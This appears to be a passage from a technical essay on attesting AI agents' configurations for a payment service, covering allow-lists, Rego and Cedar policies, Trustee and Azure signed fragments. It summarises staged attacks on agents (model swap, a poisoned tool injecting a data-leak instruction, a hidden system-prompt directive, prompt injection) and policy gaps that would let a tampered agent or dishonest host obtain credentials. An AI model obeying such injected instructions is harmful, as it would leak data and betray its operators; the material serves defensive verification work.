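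The payment service can therefore list prompts and tool lists as pairs and the other parts separately. With 4 prompts and 6 tool lists there are at most 24 pairs, so the policy needs at most 24 + 3 + 2 = 29 entries, and a fifth prompt adds at most six more. If the retailer has tested only six pairs, the policy needs 11 entries and accepts 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 configurations. A policy language can express the same dependency as a condition. The paired list still does not account for any interaction between the prompt and the model, which would be a problem for an agent like OpenCode.

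A stricter option is to keep one complete record for each agent. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose this for agents that send requests to other organisations. The agent's own organisation writes the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. With every request, the agent's host sends a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. Because one record holds all the approved values, an agent can't pass by combining the prompt from one record with the tools from another. But the retailer has to issue a token for every configuration it runs.

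### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

Nguyen and Husain also tested what exact matching adds when someone tampers with an agent. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents doing university office work such as admissions and financial aid, and staged attacks in two of them. They ran each of 14 attacks three times with every combination of five wordings and five models, for 75 trials per attack. A majority vote of five judge models determined whether the attack in each trial had been stopped. The containment rate is the share of attacks stopped.

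The researchers measured containment with no defence, then again after adding each of four defences in turn: signed requests, certificate checks, a check of the agent's configuration, and limits on its tool calls. The configuration check ran just before the model did. It compared the running model and the web-search tool with their approved versions, and a hash of the system prompt with the stored hash.

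Three of the attacks changed the configuration:

- In the model swap, the researchers ran the registrar's agent on GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of its approved model.
- In the tool attack, they replaced the web-search tool with a version that returned false content and an instruction to leak data.
- In the prompt attack, they added a hidden directive to the system prompt.

| Attack | No defence | Just before the configuration check | With the configuration check |
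|---|---|---|---|
| Model swap | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tool tampering | 79% | 81% | 100% |
| Prompt tampering | 27% | 27% (inferred) | 100% |

Without the check, the models refused most of the poisoned tool's instructions but followed the altered prompt in most trials. Nothing stopped the model swap, because the substitute did the registrar's work and had nothing suspicious to refuse. An exact comparison catches such a change even when the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal it.

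The 100% figures are less informative than the number of trials suggests, because the check refuses any request whose value differs from the approved one before a model runs. Neither the wording of the attack nor the choice of model can affect the result, so the 75 trials confirm that the researchers connected the comparison correctly but are not 75 independent tests of it. The gain of 19 percentage points on tools is also believable mainly because of how the check works. Its size alone is weak evidence, since results for attacks that none of the defences addressed moved by 10 to 25 points between steps, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise.

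The experiment has several limits as evidence for a payment service. The agent models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, most of them small models first released in 2024. Newer models might resist a poisoned tool or an altered prompt more or less often, so the figures without the check may be out of date. Some of those figures are also uncertain because three of the five models returned some empty or rate-limited replies during the early steps, and the judges may have scored these as answers. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

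The researchers tested the prompt attack only with no defence and with the configuration check. They inferred the result for the intermediate step from how the other checks work, which is reasonable because a valid signature and certificate don't depend on the prompt. The no-defence figure comes from 67 trials because framework errors spoiled the other eight.

The tool comparison was weaker than a hash. It covered one tool and compared only the names of its module and function. A poisoned version that kept both names would apparently pass, as would the rewritten tool description considered earlier, since the check didn't include descriptions. The check also ran only once, when a request entered the simulation, and did not cover other agents that the request reached later.

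The experiment's most important limit is that the agents and the check ran in the same process, and the check read the measurements directly. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package in which one organisation checks another's agent, which is closer to the payment service's position, but their attack results do not come from that package. Its reports come from the machine that hosts the agent, so a dishonest host can report the approved values while running something else. The prototype has no TEE evidence that would expose this.

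Passing the check also doesn't make an agent safe to use. Containment of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads, was 51% with no defences and 52% with all of them. An agent with an approved model, prompt and tools can still follow a malicious instruction in a customer's message.

The experiment did not include a legitimate update. Nguyen and Husain ran six ordinary tasks with and without the full set of defences, and the success rate barely changed, from 91% to 92%. The agent's configuration stayed as approved in all six tasks, so the result shows that the checks don't disturb an unchanged agent, but not how often they would wrongly refuse an updated one. A hash comparison that stops every altered prompt will also stop a prompt in which the retailer has corrected a spelling mistake, if nobody has listed the new version yet.

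### Keeping the list current

The comparison is fast. In Nguyen and Husain's timings, checking the model and the tool took 0.2 microseconds, not counting the prompt hash. Updating the list is the hard work, and most of the evidence on that comes from conventional servers.

Ruffin, Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois and IBM Research studied Keylime in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (IEEE conference proceedings, 2025). Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues summarise the findings in *PRA-TLS* (2026). Unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The study also found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid IMA's detection altogether, so a compromised machine could pass. Dynamically generated policies reduced these problems, but the verifier still had to monitor the machines continuously over the network.

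The five weaknesses mean that an unlisted file is certain to fail appraisal only if the machine measures it. The false alarms are a more direct warning for an agent's operator, because they came from routine maintenance.

A single server update can require many new allow-list entries. *SLEUTH* (2018) tested an attack-detection system on Ubuntu servers and recorded one software upgrade that changed 110 packages and several thousand program and script files. An exact list of file hashes would have needed a new hash for each changed file that the machine measured. The system avoided this with one rule that trusted files installed by the standard update program, and it raised no alarms over more than 10,000 downloaded files.

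Keylime still uses an allow-list, but its policy tool can build the list from a package repository, so an administrator can get the new hashes from the same place as the new software. This saves the administrator from typing in the hashes, but it also removes much of the scrutiny. If a program lists everything in the repository, whoever can publish there decides what the verifier accepts.

An agent has far fewer parts than an operating system, but they can change much more often. With separate lists, a new prompt for the refund agent needs one entry, which a person could reasonably review. But at the release rate of the coding agent OpenCode, a list of program hashes would have needed about two new entries a day, and a reviewer who approves that many may soon stop reading them closely.

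*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes the same difficulty with scripts that web pages load from other sites. If the policy lets recently changed scripts load, a malicious one may get through. Blocking a harmless script because it has changed may break part of the page until an administrator updates the policy, but the administrator at least has a blocked script to investigate.

An operator who controls an update can avoid the interruption by listing the new version before deploying it. Dstack enforces this order. Phala's developer reference page *addComposeHash* states that the owner must register the new hash before Phala's cloud service will accept the update. The false alarms in the Keylime study, by contrast, came from unexpected updates.

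The refund agent's prompt and sampling settings are easy to list. The retailer writes both, so it can send the payment service a new entry a day before release. It can do the same for a new model version if it holds the weights file, because it decides when to install the file. With a hosted model, the retailer can list a new version name in advance only if the provider announces it and the retailer chooses when to switch.

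Listing each version in advance takes time, sometimes a lot. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes a process in which several people must sign each change to the list and then wait for a time lock to expire. A one-day wait would do little harm if the retailer were only improving the agent's tone. But if the retailer had discovered that prompt 11 lets the agent pay large refunds without confirmation, the same wait would delay the corrected prompt while the payment service kept accepting the faulty one.

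The outside server that looks up orders is harder to accommodate, because its operator may rewrite a tool description without warning, producing a hash that isn't on the list. The payment service then refuses the agent a new credential until somebody reads the new description, even if the operator only fixed a typo. Customers may wait for refunds in the meantime. If the change is malicious, the same refusal keeps a compromised agent from getting a new credential.

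## Rules written in a policy language

The payment service may accept any temperature up to 0.3. With an allow-list, it would have to enter 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and every other value the retailer might choose. A rule-based policy states the limit once, as a condition that a program checks against the evidence.

Several attestation services write such conditions in Rego. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that takes a policy and a set of facts and returns a decision.

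### How Rego works

A Rego policy reads two documents, `input` and `data`, in JSON, a text format for named values. For the refund agent, `input` contains the claims from the evidence, and `data` contains what the policy's owner supplied beforehand, such as approved hashes. A rule gives a name a value if every condition in its body holds:

```
allow if {
    input.temperature <= 0.3
    input.prompt_release >= 12
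}
```

Here `allow` is true if the temperature is at most 0.3 and the prompt's release number is at least 12. If the policy has a second rule named `allow`, then `allow` is also true whenever that rule's conditions are met. Conditions inside one rule therefore combine with "and", while rules with the same name combine with "or".

If a condition fails, `allow` becomes undefined, meaning it has no value, rather than false. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that an expression referring to an undefined value is also undefined, so this rule also fails if the evidence contains no temperature. The line `default allow := false` makes `allow` false in all these cases. Styra's *Rego Keyword*, documentation from the company that OPA's creators founded, presents this as the way to deny access by default, so that the program requesting a decision always gets an answer.

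A missing claim doesn't always lead to a refusal. Suppose the payment service must exclude machines in debug mode. The condition `input.debug == false` fails for a machine whose evidence has no debug claim. The seemingly equivalent condition `not input.debug == true` lets that machine pass, because `not` succeeds when the expression after it is undefined.

### From evidence to a secret in Trustee

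Trustee is the verifier of Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers inside TEEs. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes its three services. The Key Broker Service receives requests and releases secrets, the Attestation Service judges evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the reference values. If the payment service ran Trustee and stored the refund agent's credential there, a request would go as follows:

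1. The retailer's machine asks the Key Broker Service for the credential by its path.
2. The machine supplies its evidence, which the Key Broker Service passes to the Attestation Service.
3. The Attestation Service checks the evidence and runs the attestation policy over its claims, with the reference values as `data`.
4. The result is a signed token containing a grade for each aspect of the machine that the policy covers.
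5. The Key Broker Service runs the resource policy over the token and the requested path, then releases the credential or refuses it.

The attestation policy is thus an appraisal policy for evidence, and the resource policy is an appraisal policy for attestation results. A machine can satisfy the first and fail the second. In Confidential DevHub's *Restrict resource access in Trustee*, three workloads pass attestation and request the key to a fraud dataset, but the resource policy allows only one of them to receive it.

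According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, the attestation policy generally reflects how the machine boots, while the resource policy is generally specific to the workload. Resource policies can also read individual fields of initdata, the configuration document whose hash the hardware reports. If the retailer put the agent's manifest in initdata, the payment service could write its conditions on prompts and tools in the resource policy without changing the attestation policy.

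#### The grades in the token

The grades come from an Internet-Draft, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), which defines eight claims about a machine, including one for its configuration and one for its executables. Each claim's value is a whole number that falls into one of four tiers. Standard values from 2 to 31 are affirming, 32 to 95 are warnings, and 96 upwards are contraindicated, meaning that the verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in that respect. The fourth tier, "none", means that the verifier reached no conclusion.

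| Value | Tier | Configuration | Executables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Affirming | Known and approved | Only approved programs, scripts and files loaded, during and after boot |
| 3 | Affirming | No known vulnerabilities | Only approved programs loaded during boot |
| 32 | Warning | Known vulnerabilities | All files recognised, but some have known flaws |
| 33 | Warning | Not defined | Unrecognised files in memory |
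| 36 | Warning | Security-relevant parts unavailable to the verifier | Not defined |
| 96 | Contraindicated | Unacceptable vulnerabilities | Files in memory that should not be there |

If several values fit a claim, the verifier must choose one from the worst applicable tier. A machine with an approved prompt and a setting that has a known weakness would get 32 for its configuration, although the prompt alone would get a 2. This rule applies within a single claim and doesn't combine the grades for configuration and executables into an overall verdict.

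Rego does not apply the worst-tier rule automatically. If one rule sets `configuration` to 2, another sets it to 32, and the conditions of both hold, OPA returns an error. The policy author has to chain the alternatives with `else`, starting with the worst tier, 96, because OPA stops at the first match.

The payment service could give prompt 11 a configuration grade of 32 and issue its agents a credential with a lower refund limit. It could instead assign 96 if it decides that paying large refunds without confirmation is unacceptable.

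#### A sample policy, followed by hand

Red Hat publishes sample policies for its build of Trustee. The attestation policy starts with defaults of 33 for executables, 97 for hardware and 36 for configuration. It then replaces each default if the evidence satisfies the conditions for a better grade. Red Hat's *配置信任值、策略和 secret*, a Chinese-language page with a longer version of the sample, includes these rules for AMD processors:

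- Executables get a 3 if the launch measurement is on the list of reference values.
- Hardware gets a 2 if four firmware version numbers are on their lists.
- Configuration gets a 2 if debugging and migration are off and six other settings are on their lists. It gets a 3 if only the first two conditions hold.

Suppose a machine has a listed measurement, listed firmware and debugging switched on. Its executables get 3 and its hardware gets 2. Neither configuration rule applies, so its configuration keeps the default of 36. That grade means relevant information was unavailable to the verifier, but here the debug setting was available and unacceptable. A resource policy that requires an affirming result refuses the machine in either case, but someone investigating the refusal would look for missing evidence.

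The default for executables is more serious because a program with an unknown measurement keeps the grade 33, which is only a warning. A resource policy that refused only contraindicated results could then release the credential to a machine running unapproved software.

A grade is also only as informative as the policy that assigned it. For Intel machines in Microsoft's cloud, the longer sample policy makes five checks before it gives the hardware a 2. The sample in Red Hat's English guide has three of those checks commented out, so it assigns the same 2 after checking only the type and vendor of the evidence. Voit and colleagues leave it to each verifier to publish what it evaluates.

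Policies from different documents may be incompatible. An example resource policy from Confidential Containers requires a grade of exactly 2 for executables and describes that grade in the words the AR4SI draft uses for 3. Red Hat's attestation policy never gives executables a 2. An administrator who combined the two policies would refuse every machine, including the correct ones.

### A policy for the refund agent

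The payment service wants an approved model, no tools beyond those it has reviewed, a temperature of at most 0.3, and prompt release 12 or later. To test the tools, it needs a hash for each tool in the evidence instead of one hash for the whole list. A first attempt could read:

```
package refund

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.model_hash in data.approved_models
    unapproved := {t | some t in input.tools; not t in data.approved_tools}
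    count(unapproved) == 0
    input.temperature <= 0.3
    input.prompt_release >= 12
}
```

The line that defines `unapproved` is a comprehension, an expression that builds a collection, in this case of the agent's tools that are missing from the approved list. The next line requires that collection to be empty, so the rule holds only if every tool the agent has is on the approved list.

In this example, three agents all run an approved model. Agent A has three approved tools, a temperature of 0.2 and prompt 12. Agent B is the same except that it runs prompt 11. Agent C has a temperature of 0.3 and prompt 12, and its evidence contains no tools claim.

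| Condition | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash is approved | True | True | True |
| No unapproved tools | True | True | True |
| Temperature is at most 0.3 | True | True | True |
| Prompt release is at least 12 | True | False | True |
| Value of `allow` | True | False | True |

The results for A and B are what the payment service wants. For B, the last condition fails, so the rule gives `allow` no value and the default makes it false. Agent C passes but should not. Its evidence lists no tools, so the comprehension produces an empty collection and the count is zero. According to Open Policy Agent, a comprehension is never undefined, so the missing claim does not stop the rule as a missing temperature would.

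The first attempt has two further faults, because OPA sorts values of different types in a fixed order, with null (JSON's marker for "no value") before all numbers and all numbers before text. An agent that reports its temperature as null therefore passes the test for "at most 0.3". This could easily happen by accident, because a program may use null to mean the model provider's default, which may be much higher. The text "11" also counts as greater than the number 12. The Internet-Drafts for AI agents represent versions as text, so a verifier that copied a version claim into `input` unchanged would accept every old prompt.

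Three more conditions in the rule's body correct all of this:

```
    data.confirm_tool in input.tools
    is_number(input.temperature)
    is_number(input.prompt_release)
```

The first added line requires the tool that the agent uses to ask customers to confirm large refunds. Agent C now fails because it reports no tools. The line also excludes an agent that runs prompt 12 with a tool list from before the confirmation tool existed. Separate allow-lists would accept that combination.

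Some verifiers don't permit every Rego function. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) lists the functions that Intel's hosted verifier permits, and `is_number` is not among them. A policy author could instead exclude values that aren't numbers by setting both a lower and an upper limit. Requiring a temperature of at least 0 excludes null, and requiring a release number below 100,000 excludes text.

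### How much the rule accepts

A policy language does not by itself replace lists. The refund policy's first condition is an ordinary allow-list of model hashes, and most of Red Hat's sample consists of membership tests. One of them concerns the security version number, which a manufacturer raises when it fixes a vulnerability. Since later numbers should be safer, a minimum would seem natural, but the sample tests whether the number is in a list:

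`input.sample.svn in data.reference.svn`

If the list of accepted versions contains 3 and 4, a machine with the corrected version 5 gets the default grade for unrecognised hardware until an administrator adds 5. The administrator also has to remove 3 when it becomes unsafe. If the policy sets a minimum version instead, version 5 passes at once, and raising the minimum to 4 excludes every earlier version. Intel's tool for building policies converts a claim named as a minimum version into a "greater than or equal to" test in Rego, while the other claims in the example become tests for equality.

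Rego can express either approach, and the author's choice of operator determines how often someone must make a decision. Suppose the refund agent's four live prompts are releases 11 to 14, the oldest of its six tool lists lacks the confirmation tool, and everything else in use satisfies the policy. Separate allow-lists without prompt 11 would accept 3 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 108 combinations. The corrected rule accepts 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 90, because it refuses the 18 that include the oldest tool list.

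The rule also accepts configurations that are not in use and that nobody has tested. If the payment service has approved eight tools, an agent must have the confirmation tool and may have any combination of the other seven, which allows 2⁷ = 128 sets of tools. Some of these may work badly. For example, an agent without the order-lookup tool might take the customer's word that an order exists. The rule also accepts every temperature from 0 to 0.3 and every future prompt.

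Future prompts are the most doubtful part of the policy. When the retailer publishes prompt 15, its agents can get credentials without the delay that an allow-list would cause. But nobody at the payment service has read prompt 15, and it might no longer contain the instruction to confirm large refunds. The condition `input.prompt_release >= 12` only checks a number that the retailer assigned. Unlike an allow-list of prompt hashes, it protects the service only if the retailer keeps the instruction in every later release and something such as a signed manifest ties each number to one text.

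The payment service can combine the two approaches by treating the parts differently. A numerical limit suits the temperature, because the service understands what every value in the range means. A new prompt can change in any direction, so a list of hashes is safer there. The service can also record in `data` which prompts the retailer has tested with each model:

`input.prompt_release in data.tested[input.model_hash]`

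If the record has no entry for a model, the expression is undefined and the policy rejects the agent. This condition excludes untested pairs of model and prompt, but someone has to update the record for every new pair.

Limits and lists can both be stored outside the policy's text. According to Confidential Containers' *Reference Values*, Trustee accepts numbers, true-or-false values and any other JSON as reference values, and Red Hat's examples give each one an expiry date. The payment service could store the minimum release number as a reference value and raise it from 12 to 13 without changing the Rego code. Anyone who can edit the reference values can then change the outcome as much as someone who can edit the policy.

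### Policies enforced inside the guest

Confidential Containers also uses Rego inside the machine being examined. It uses Kata Containers to run containers in a virtual machine, called the guest. A program in the guest, the Kata agent (not an AI agent), carries out requests from the host, such as starting a container or running a command. Since the host may be untrustworthy, the Kata agent checks each request against a Rego policy and refuses any that the policy does not permit. The policy in the Confidential DevHub example allows the host to read logs but to run only three specific commands, each of which fetches one secret from Trustee.

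For the refund agent, such a policy could stop an operator from opening a command line in the guest and editing the prompt after the machine has measured it. A policy at the verifier can't prevent this, because it runs only when the machine requests a credential.

The verifier has to know which guest policy is in force, or the host could supply one that permits everything. In Confidential DevHub's *Configure the Trustee operator*, the guest policy is delivered in initdata, so the verifier's owner adds the expected measurement to the reference values. The resource policy can then check it before releasing a secret. Contrast, the Edgeless Systems product, automates much of this work. It generates each workload's guest policy from its Kubernetes configuration, and its manifest lists the hashes of accepted policies.

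The payment service can change a rule at its verifier at any time without changing the retailer's machines. But any edit to the guest policy, even to a comment, produces a new hash that the verifier must approve, so the policy still needs an allow-list entry, however flexible its conditions are. If the retailer enforced the temperature limit inside the guest, raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 would require approving a new hash and restarting the machines.

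### Errors in policies

The most direct error is a permissive default. Red Hat's sample resource policy for Microsoft's cloud contains `default allow = true`, followed by a rule that sets `allow` to true if the token's status is affirming. In Rego, the default applies whenever the rule doesn't, so `allow` is always true. Red Hat's installation steps begin with an empty set of reference values. At that stage, an AMD machine would get the default grades 33, 97 and 36, and this policy would still release the secrets.

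Trustee's own default is only slightly stricter. According to Confidential Containers, it accepts any request whose evidence comes from a real TEE rather than the sample program used for testing. It does not check what runs in the TEE, so an attacker who rents a suitable machine could satisfy it. Red Hat has since made the choice more explicit. Its *Configure* describes a Permissive profile for development, in which the resource policy allows every request, and a Restricted profile for production.

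A second kind of error is omitting a claim that matters. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) describes a case from NCC Group's review of a Google service that runs containers in TEEs. A verifier issues a signed token about the container and the system image beneath it, and Amazon's cloud releases data if the token meets conditions the customer wrote. Google publishes production and debug versions of the system image, and the debug version allows remote login. The same approved container can run on either version.

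To exclude the debug version, the customer's policy must require "STABLE" in the `support_attributes` claim. Otherwise, an attacker could start the genuine container on a debug image, log in, copy the token and use it to get the data, and every claim the policy tested would still be correct. Google documents the claim, but Pey and colleagues thought that some readers would not realise how important it is, and they found no existing control against the mistake. They identified this possible misconfiguration while modelling threats, in Amazon's policy format and not in Rego. They did not report that any customer had made it, and they found no major vulnerabilities in the service itself.

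The Red Hat sample has a similar gap. Red Hat says its attestation policy checks five registers, partly to ensure that the machine uses the specified restrictive Kata agent policy. The rule for Intel machines checks all five, but the rule for AMD machines checks only the launch measurement and register 11. It skips register 8, where the hash of initdata goes, so the host of an AMD machine could apparently supply a more permissive guest policy and keep the same grade for executables.

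The wrong quantifier can also make a condition too weak. In Rego, a condition on a variable normally holds if at least one value satisfies it. The lines `some t in input.tools` and `t in data.approved_tools` therefore require only one approved tool, so an agent with nine malicious tools and one approved tool would pass. Open Policy Agent's documentation warns about the same mistake, using the example of a rule that is meant to exclude Bitcoin miners but is true whenever any other program is present. Rego's `every` keyword can require all the tools to be approved, but the condition is also true if the list is empty.

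Finally, the relying party may ignore the policy's result. Intel's verifier issues a signed token even when the evidence fails the customer's policies, and lists the policies that matched and those that did not. A payment service that checked only Intel's signature would accept an agent that had failed every policy. The service can prevent this by reading the two lists or by setting the `PolicyMustMatch` option, which makes Intel withhold the token unless all the policies match.

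### Testing a policy and comparing versions

Many of these errors would show up in simple tests. Rego's `with` keyword replaces `input` or parts of `data` for a single expression, so an author can try the policy on invented evidence. This test covers the case of Agent C:

```
test_missing_tools if {
    not allow with input as {"model_hash": "m2",
                             "temperature": 0.3,
                             "prompt_release": 12}
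              with data.approved_models as ["m2"]
}
```

The test fails on the first version of the refund policy, because `allow` is true. Without the last line, the policy would refuse the agent because its model was not on any list, and the test would pass without checking the tools. A safer method is to start with evidence that the policy accepts and change one thing at a time. The refund agent's four claims need one test that expects acceptance, four that each delete a claim, and four that each give a claim an unacceptable value. Further tests can cover null and text where the policy expects numbers.

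OPA can also check a policy against a schema, which describes the fields that `input` should contain. This helps catch misspelled claim names, which are always undefined. In an ordinary condition, a misspelled name makes the policy refuse every agent, and people soon notice. The mistake is easier to miss inside a comprehension or after `not`, where it may make the policy accept every agent.

Tests cover only the cases their author thought of. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, supports a more thorough check when a policy changes. Cedar has no loops, and its designers kept it simple enough for a tool to translate policies into logical formulas. A solver can then search all possible requests for one that the new policy allows and the old one denies.

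Suppose the payment service wants agents on prompt 11 to keep working for refunds of up to $50. It replaces the condition `prompt_release >= 12` with this one:

`prompt_release >= 12 || refund_limit <= 50`

An author might add an exception to a policy so that it accepts prompt 11 for small refunds. The author tests prompt 11 with a limit of $50, and the policy accepts it as intended. A solver that formally compares the old and new policies could still return prompt 3 with a limit of $50 as an example of what has changed, because the new condition accepts every old prompt for small refunds, including prompts that the service withdrew for other reasons. The author can then restrict the exception to prompt 11 and run the comparison again. The solver can't determine whether that exception is wise, but it shows the author everything the edit would newly accept.

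*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) uses Cedar to decide whether AI agents may take individual actions. In one example, an agent requesting to put new software into production collects signed statements from three separate services about the tests, the code review and a security scan. A Cedar policy permits the deployment if the tests passed and cover at least 80% of the code, two people approved it, and there are no unresolved comments or serious vulnerabilities. Cedar denies everything else by default.

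Before the policy runs, a separate program checks that each statement has a valid signature, concerns this request and has not expired, and that no required statement is missing. A payment service could do the same with Rego. If a program rejected any evidence without a tools claim before evaluating the policy, the error with Agent C could not occur. Salfeld-Nebgen adds that the system guarantees that it enforces the policy faithfully, and that the organisation remains responsible for whether the policy is right.

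The Common Expression Language (CEL), developed at Google, is smaller than Rego or Cedar. A CEL policy is a single expression over values supplied by the surrounding program, and its evaluation always finishes. The refund agent's conditions would fit in one expression. If a claim is missing, or if the policy compares text with a number, CEL reports an error where Rego might continue, so the text "11" would not pass as a release above 12. The surrounding program must then treat the error as a refusal. CEL is less suited to larger policies because it has no named rules to divide the conditions among. For a payment service with different requirements for many retailers, Rego would probably be easier to maintain.

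## Accepting a signer, an evaluation or a property instead of a listed version

If the payment service uses an allow-list, it rejects the refund agent's prompt 15 until somebody there adds the prompt's hash. If it sets a minimum release number instead, it accepts the prompt at once, but only because the retailer numbered it 15. For better grounds to accept a version it has never seen, the service can look at who signed it, how it performed in a test, or what the agent does while it runs.

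### Trusting a signing key

Intel's SGX is a TEE technology that protects part of a single program, called an enclave. Its evidence contains two values that a policy can check. MRENCLAVE is a hash of the enclave's code and initial data, so it differs from build to build. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key that verifies the enclave's signature, so it stays the same for every build signed with the matching private key. A policy that requires a particular MRSIGNER therefore accepts later builds signed with that key without having to be edited.

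A software company may sign all its products with one key, so a policy that checks only MRSIGNER would also accept the company's other programs. Intel's policy tool therefore lets a policy also require a product number and a minimum security version number. A sample in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release Policy (SKR) Examples for Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires a signer, an MRENCLAVE value and a security version number greater than 1. The MRENCLAVE condition makes that policy an allow-list with one entry, because no other build from the same signer can pass.

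Amazon's Nitro Enclaves offer the same choice, because their evidence can include a measurement of the certificate that signed the enclave image as well as the measurements of the image itself.

Container operators also use signatures to admit new versions. The program described in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* accepts images based on the signer's identity, which can be a person's e-mail address or an automated build process. One sample pattern is apparently meant to cover every build process in all of a company's code repositories. Anyone who can add a build process to any of those repositories can then get an image accepted. A Microsoft tutorial describes two settings for images that are unsigned or have an untrusted signer. "Deny" stops them from starting, while "Audit" lets them start and marks them as noncompliant.

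These container checks run in the retailer's own cluster, so the payment service can rely on them only if the evidence also covers the program that performs them and that program's settings.

### Azure's policy fragments

Microsoft's Azure cloud checks signatures inside the measured machine. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying design. As in Confidential Containers, a program in the virtual machine, here called the guest agent, checks the host's commands against a measured policy. For example, before the agent mounts a container image layer, it compares the layer's hash with those in the policy.

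Fragments make it possible to add an image without changing the policy's hash or restarting the machine. A fragment is a separately signed piece of policy that describes additional containers. An import statement in the original policy specifies which fragments the guest agent may add, by issuer, feed and minimum security version number (SVN). The feed is a name for what the fragment represents, typically the image's name according to *az confcom*, Microsoft's manual for the command-line tool.

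For the refund agent, suppose the import statement names the retailer as issuer, `refund-agent` as the feed and 12 as the minimum SVN. The payment service reads this policy once and adds its hash to the reference values. The retailer can then release prompt 15 as follows:

1. It stores the prompt as a file in the container image, which changes the hash of one layer.
2. It generates a fragment that lists the new layer hashes, with the feed `refund-agent` and the SVN 15.
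3. It signs the fragment and encloses the certificates that lead to its signing key. The issuer's identifier, in a format called did:x509, combines a certificate fingerprint with optional conditions such as a subject name, as Chamayou (2026) explains.
4. It uploads the signed fragment to the image registry.
5. The host passes the fragment to the guest agent in a request to update a running task, for which Microsoft's *package ctrdtaskapi* (2023) defines the field.
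6. The guest agent checks the signature and the SVN. It also checks that the issuer matches the enclosed certificates and that the policy allows this issuer and feed, a test that *sign1util* (2024), the documentation of a signing tool for developers, describes.

If every check succeeds, the guest agent lets the new container start. The same import statement gives these results for other fragments:

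| Fragment | Issuer | Feed | SVN | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 15 | Retailer | refund-agent | 15 | Accepted |
| Prompt 11 | Retailer | refund-agent | 11 | Refused |
| The retailer's marketing assistant | Retailer | marketing | 20 | Refused |
| Prompt 15, altered and signed by the host | Host | refund-agent | 15 | Refused |
| Prompt 16, without the confirmation instruction | Retailer | refund-agent | 16 | Accepted |

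The policy's hash is the same in all five cases, so the payment service needs no new reference value. But that hash doesn't show whether a machine is running prompt 12 or prompt 15. If the service has to distinguish them, the measured software can put the fragment's hash in the part of the hardware report that the guest fills in.

Anyone who approves such a policy should look for other signers in it. Microsoft's tool adds default fragments for common tasks, such as mounting storage and secrets, unless the author excludes them. A policy with these fragments also accepts Microsoft's signature. The author can also allow wildcards in environment variables. If the retailer supplied the prompt through a variable with a wildcard, the operator could replace the prompt without a new signature. A fragment generated in debug mode permits a command line inside the container, and its signature is as valid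 as any other.

### The argument for trusting a signer

The payment service can justify accepting prompt 15 on the retailer's signature if three premises hold:

1. Only the retailer can produce the signature.
2. The retailer signs a prompt only after reviewing it.
3. The review covers what the payment service needs, which here is the confirmation of large refunds.

The first premise fails if someone steals the key. The thief can then approve any prompt, and the minimum SVN does not prevent this because the thief chooses the SVN. If the payment service kept an allow-list of prompt hashes instead, the stolen key would not help, because the hash of the thief's prompt would not be on the list.

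An automated build process weakens the second premise if it signs whatever the retailer's developers merge. The signature then identifies the process but doesn't show that anyone read the prompt. The histories of coding agents give little reason to assume that someone did, because their developers rarely mentioned safety when they changed rules on permissions.

The third premise can fail even if the retailer is honest and careful. Suppose customers complain about having to confirm refunds, so the retailer drops the instruction in prompt 16. Its reviewers read the new text, like it and sign it. The result is as bad for the payment service as prompt 11.

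In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues accept that a valid signature doesn't make its issuer honest. But they also doubt the alternative of having each user review the code before trusting it. Reviewers miss critical flaws for years. Cloud services often change weekly, sometimes to fix a vulnerability in a hurry, and a policy that waits for every user to review the fix leaves the vulnerable code running.

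They propose accepting signed versions quickly and making every signature leave a public record, so that an auditor can later identify who approved a bad version. Tinfoil (2025), which sells access to AI models in TEEs, does something similar. Its client software compares an enclave's measurement with one in a public log and refuses to connect if they differ. The client doesn't need its own list, but a logged version may still be unsafe. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes this point, citing vulnerabilities found in open-source software.

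A public record deters a retailer that would suffer from exposure, but it deters a thief less and doesn't recover a refund the agent has already paid. Trusting the signer is therefore easier to justify for the loop code, where the retailer and the payment service mostly want the same thing, than for a prompt that decides when customers must confirm.

### Requiring a signed test result

A signature can also depend on a task. In Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' scheme, a company signs a delegation policy that names a task, the TEE configuration that may perform it and a template for the resulting claim. A TEE with that configuration performs the task and signs the claim with a temporary key, which the hardware evidence ties to the measured program. They use this to build software, but the task could instead be testing the refund agent.

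Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind for language models. It lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and it keeps the test questions from the model's provider:

1. A TEE starts from a public image, creates a key pair and publishes evidence that contains the public key.
2. The provider and the auditor check the evidence. The provider then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
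3. The TEE runs the test code against the model in a sandbox and obtains a single score.
4. It publishes a signed statement that binds the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
5. Later, a TEE that serves customers fetches this statement, hashes the model it has received and stops if the hash doesn't match.

The published design binds a score to a model. An agent's result would also have to cover the other parts that affect its behaviour, so the signed statement for the refund agent could contain:

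(Hash(model), Hash(prompt), Hash(tool list), temperature, Hash(loop code), Hash(test code), Hash(test data), score)

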